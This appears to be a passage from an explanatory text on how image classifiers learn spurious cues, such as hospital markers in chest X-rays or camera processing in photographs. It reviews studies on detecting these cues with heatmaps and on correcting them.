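A more serious case is a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained the network on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. They measured its performance by the AUC, the probability that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. The network reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

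The first figure was high partly because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had the label "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. Ranking patients only by hospital would have given an AUC of 0.861. When the researchers tested the network on each institution separately, so that recognising the hospital could not help, its AUC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

To test whether an X-ray reveals its hospital, the researchers trained another network to identify the hospital. It was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each of the two hospitals. Its class activation maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. These heatmaps show that the token reveals the hospital, but they don't show that the pneumonia network used it, because they come from a different network.

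Zech and colleagues conclude that most parts of an X-ray, not only the token, contain signs of its origin. On average, about 36 of the 49 positions in the map each identified NIH as the source with at least 95% certainty, and the token stood out only after the researchers subtracted the map's average. However, positions in a last convolutional layer have large, overlapping receptive fields, so some of them may have responded to the same token.

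A further experiment tested whether networks use a patient's hospital to predict pneumonia. The researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals. In every set, five per cent of the patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied between sets.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC, same institutions | AUC, Indiana |
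|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more the rates differed, the better the networks seemed to perform at the institutions they had trained on. In Indiana, the network trained on the balanced set did best. The values in the last column are uncertain because Indiana supplied only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, but the gap between the two AUCs was statistically significant for all four unequal sets and not for the balanced one.

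*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found the same kind of fault in networks for detecting COVID-19. Developers had often taken the X-rays of infected patients from one source and the rest from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis. Heatmaps highlighted side markers and image edges as well as the lungs. According to *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, DeGrave and colleagues also used generative networks, which can alter an X-ray to show what would change the classifier's diagnosis.

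The COVID-19 networks did badly on X-rays from new hospitals. But DeGrave and colleagues warn that a good result at another hospital doesn't prove that a network relies on signs of disease. If both hospitals place markers similarly, a network that relies on markers can do well at both.

### Cues that have no location

A tag or a metal token occupies a particular part of an image, so a heatmap can point to it. Contrast doesn't, because it depends on how all the pixels differ from one another. Suppose a classifier's score is simply the variance of the N pixel values xᵢ, whose mean is m. The gradient at each pixel is then

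2(xᵢ − m) / N.

For four pixels with values 1, 1, 5 and 9, the mean is 4 and the gradients are −1.5, −1.5, 0.5 and 2.5. Each gradient is half the pixel's difference from the mean, so the heatmap shows the image with its average brightness subtracted. On a chest X-ray, it would highlight dark lungs and bright bones, which might reassure a doctor even though the classifier had measured only contrast.

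This can happen with real data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that are each designed to detect one possible cue. If such a network can separate X-rays with COVID-19 from those without, the dataset contains that cue. In the public dataset COVIDx, both sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis. Three datasets prepared by medical professionals had neither problem.

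In *Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task*, Jackson, Bonner and colleagues (2020) studied another such cue, the camera used to take each photograph. Their network had to distinguish two manufacturers' shampoo bottles by tiny differences in the printed batch code, which even experts find hard to see. They already knew that a network could learn to recognise the camera instead if each manufacturer's bottles had been photographed with different cameras. They took 3,090 new photographs with five kinds of phone, using each kind equally often for both manufacturers, then recreated the fault by leaving some combinations of phone and manufacturer out of the training set.

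A ResNet-34 trained on all combinations of manufacturer and phone was 97.4% accurate. When each manufacturer's training photographs came from a different pair of phones, accuracy on a balanced test set fell to 50.5%, about the same as guessing. For photographs from the phones used for the first manufacturer, the network always chose that manufacturer.

The researchers also slightly changed a photograph to flip each network's answer, then amplified the changes to make them visible. For the network trained on balanced data, the changes were concentrated around the batch code and other visible features of the bottle. For the faulty network, they appeared as coloured bands across blank areas. The bands suggested that this network was using something other than the code, but did not show what it was.

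In further experiments, networks could often identify the phone from a random 32×32-pixel crop of a 1,024×1,024 photograph. An Inception-V3 was right 94.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and on average the crop's position made no difference. Randomising the colours hardly affected a ResNet-34, so colour settings can't be the main clue. The researchers think the most likely cause is the phones' own image processing, such as sharpening and compression, but they don't consider this proven.

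### Finding a fault that nobody suspects

The most famous example of a fault found by an explanation is a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow. Ribeiro and colleagues created this fault on purpose to test LIME, by choosing 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 students who knew some machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier at first, but only three did after seeing LIME's explanations. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

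The result shows that an explanation can help people notice a fault, but snow is easy to see and almost half the students had already thought of it. In 2022, Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran a harder test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added artificial cues, such as a tag, a stripe or a blurred background, to training images and checked that the resulting networks relied on these cues. They then tested whether heatmaps, concept directions and rankings of the most influential training images would reveal the cue to someone who didn't know what to look for.

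None of these methods was reliable when the cue was unknown, and blur was especially hard to detect. Heatmaps also sometimes highlighted cues that the network didn't rely on. If a heatmap highlighted a tag, someone would need to remove the tag from the image and run the network again before concluding that there was a fault.

### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' marks

In medicine, researchers can also check a heatmap against an expert's opinion of where the disease is. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Adriel Saporta and colleagues compared seven heatmap methods with outlines that radiologists had drawn around signs of disease. A separate group of radiologists marked the same X-rays to show how closely experts agree.

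Grad-CAM generally matched the outlines best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the second group of radiologists. Grad-CAM trailed the radiologists most on signs of disease that were small or had complicated shapes, as one would expect from its coarse grid. It did better when the network was more confident.

If a heatmap doesn't match the areas radiologists consider important, the network may have used the wrong part of the X-ray, or it may have used the right part and the heatmap is inaccurate. A network can still have a fault when the heatmap does match. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux used one network to isolate the lungs before another classified the X-ray. The heatmaps agreed with areas that radiologists considered important, but the researchers still found signs of dataset bias.

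### Correcting the fault

When researchers know the cue, the simplest remedy is to change the training data so that the cue no longer predicts the label. This worked for the shampoo bottles. A ResNet-34 trained on photographs from only two phones, each used for both manufacturers, was 95.7% accurate on test photographs from all five phones. For pneumonia, balancing the data from the two institutions removed most of the gap in performance between them and Indiana, although the network's apparent accuracy fell.

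Another remedy is to keep the data and change the training. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) deals with the direction in which the X-ray beam passes through the chest. This can be a sign of illness, because patients too ill to stand often have their X-rays taken from front to back. The researchers trained a network whose predictions didn't depend on the direction, and it did better than an ordinary network on X-rays from an outside hospital.

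In *Finding and removing Clever Hans* (2022), Christopher Anders and colleagues clustered heatmaps to look for cues, such as the coloured patches beside harmless moles in a collection of skin photographs, and then tried two remedies. One adds the cue to images of other classes and trains the network further. The other removes the cue's direction from a layer's activations without retraining. Both reduced the network's reliance on the cues, but the second can also remove useful information if the direction also represents a real feature.

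These corrections work only for cues that somebody has identified. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) therefore recommends checking the data before training, and offers software that selects X-rays for people to review. It also warns that collecting more data doesn't necessarily help, since the new images may contain the same cue.

Visualisation can also show that researchers are trying to correct the wrong fault. In 2026, Zheng and colleagues examined the network for counting bacterial colonies, which is 92.1% accurate overall but has difficulty telling apart clusters of three or more. Its developers had blamed this on the uneven training data, in which half of the 28,418 images show a single colony and only 3.5% show six.

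Zheng and colleagues plotted the network's final-layer outputs as points on a plane, and also used feature visualisation and heatmaps. They concluded that the main problem was how similar the clusters of colonies look, since a fourth colony in a tight group may hardly change how the group looks. The class sizes support this, because the network reportedly has difficulty with the colonies even though there are nearly three times as many images of three colonies as of bubbles and dust.

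The visualisations led Zheng and colleagues to recommend models that take visual similarity into account or estimate the density of colonies, instead of balancing the classes, but they did not change the network itself. Retraining the same network on equal numbers of images from each class would test their conclusion more directly. If the class sizes were the problem, most of the confusion should disappear.
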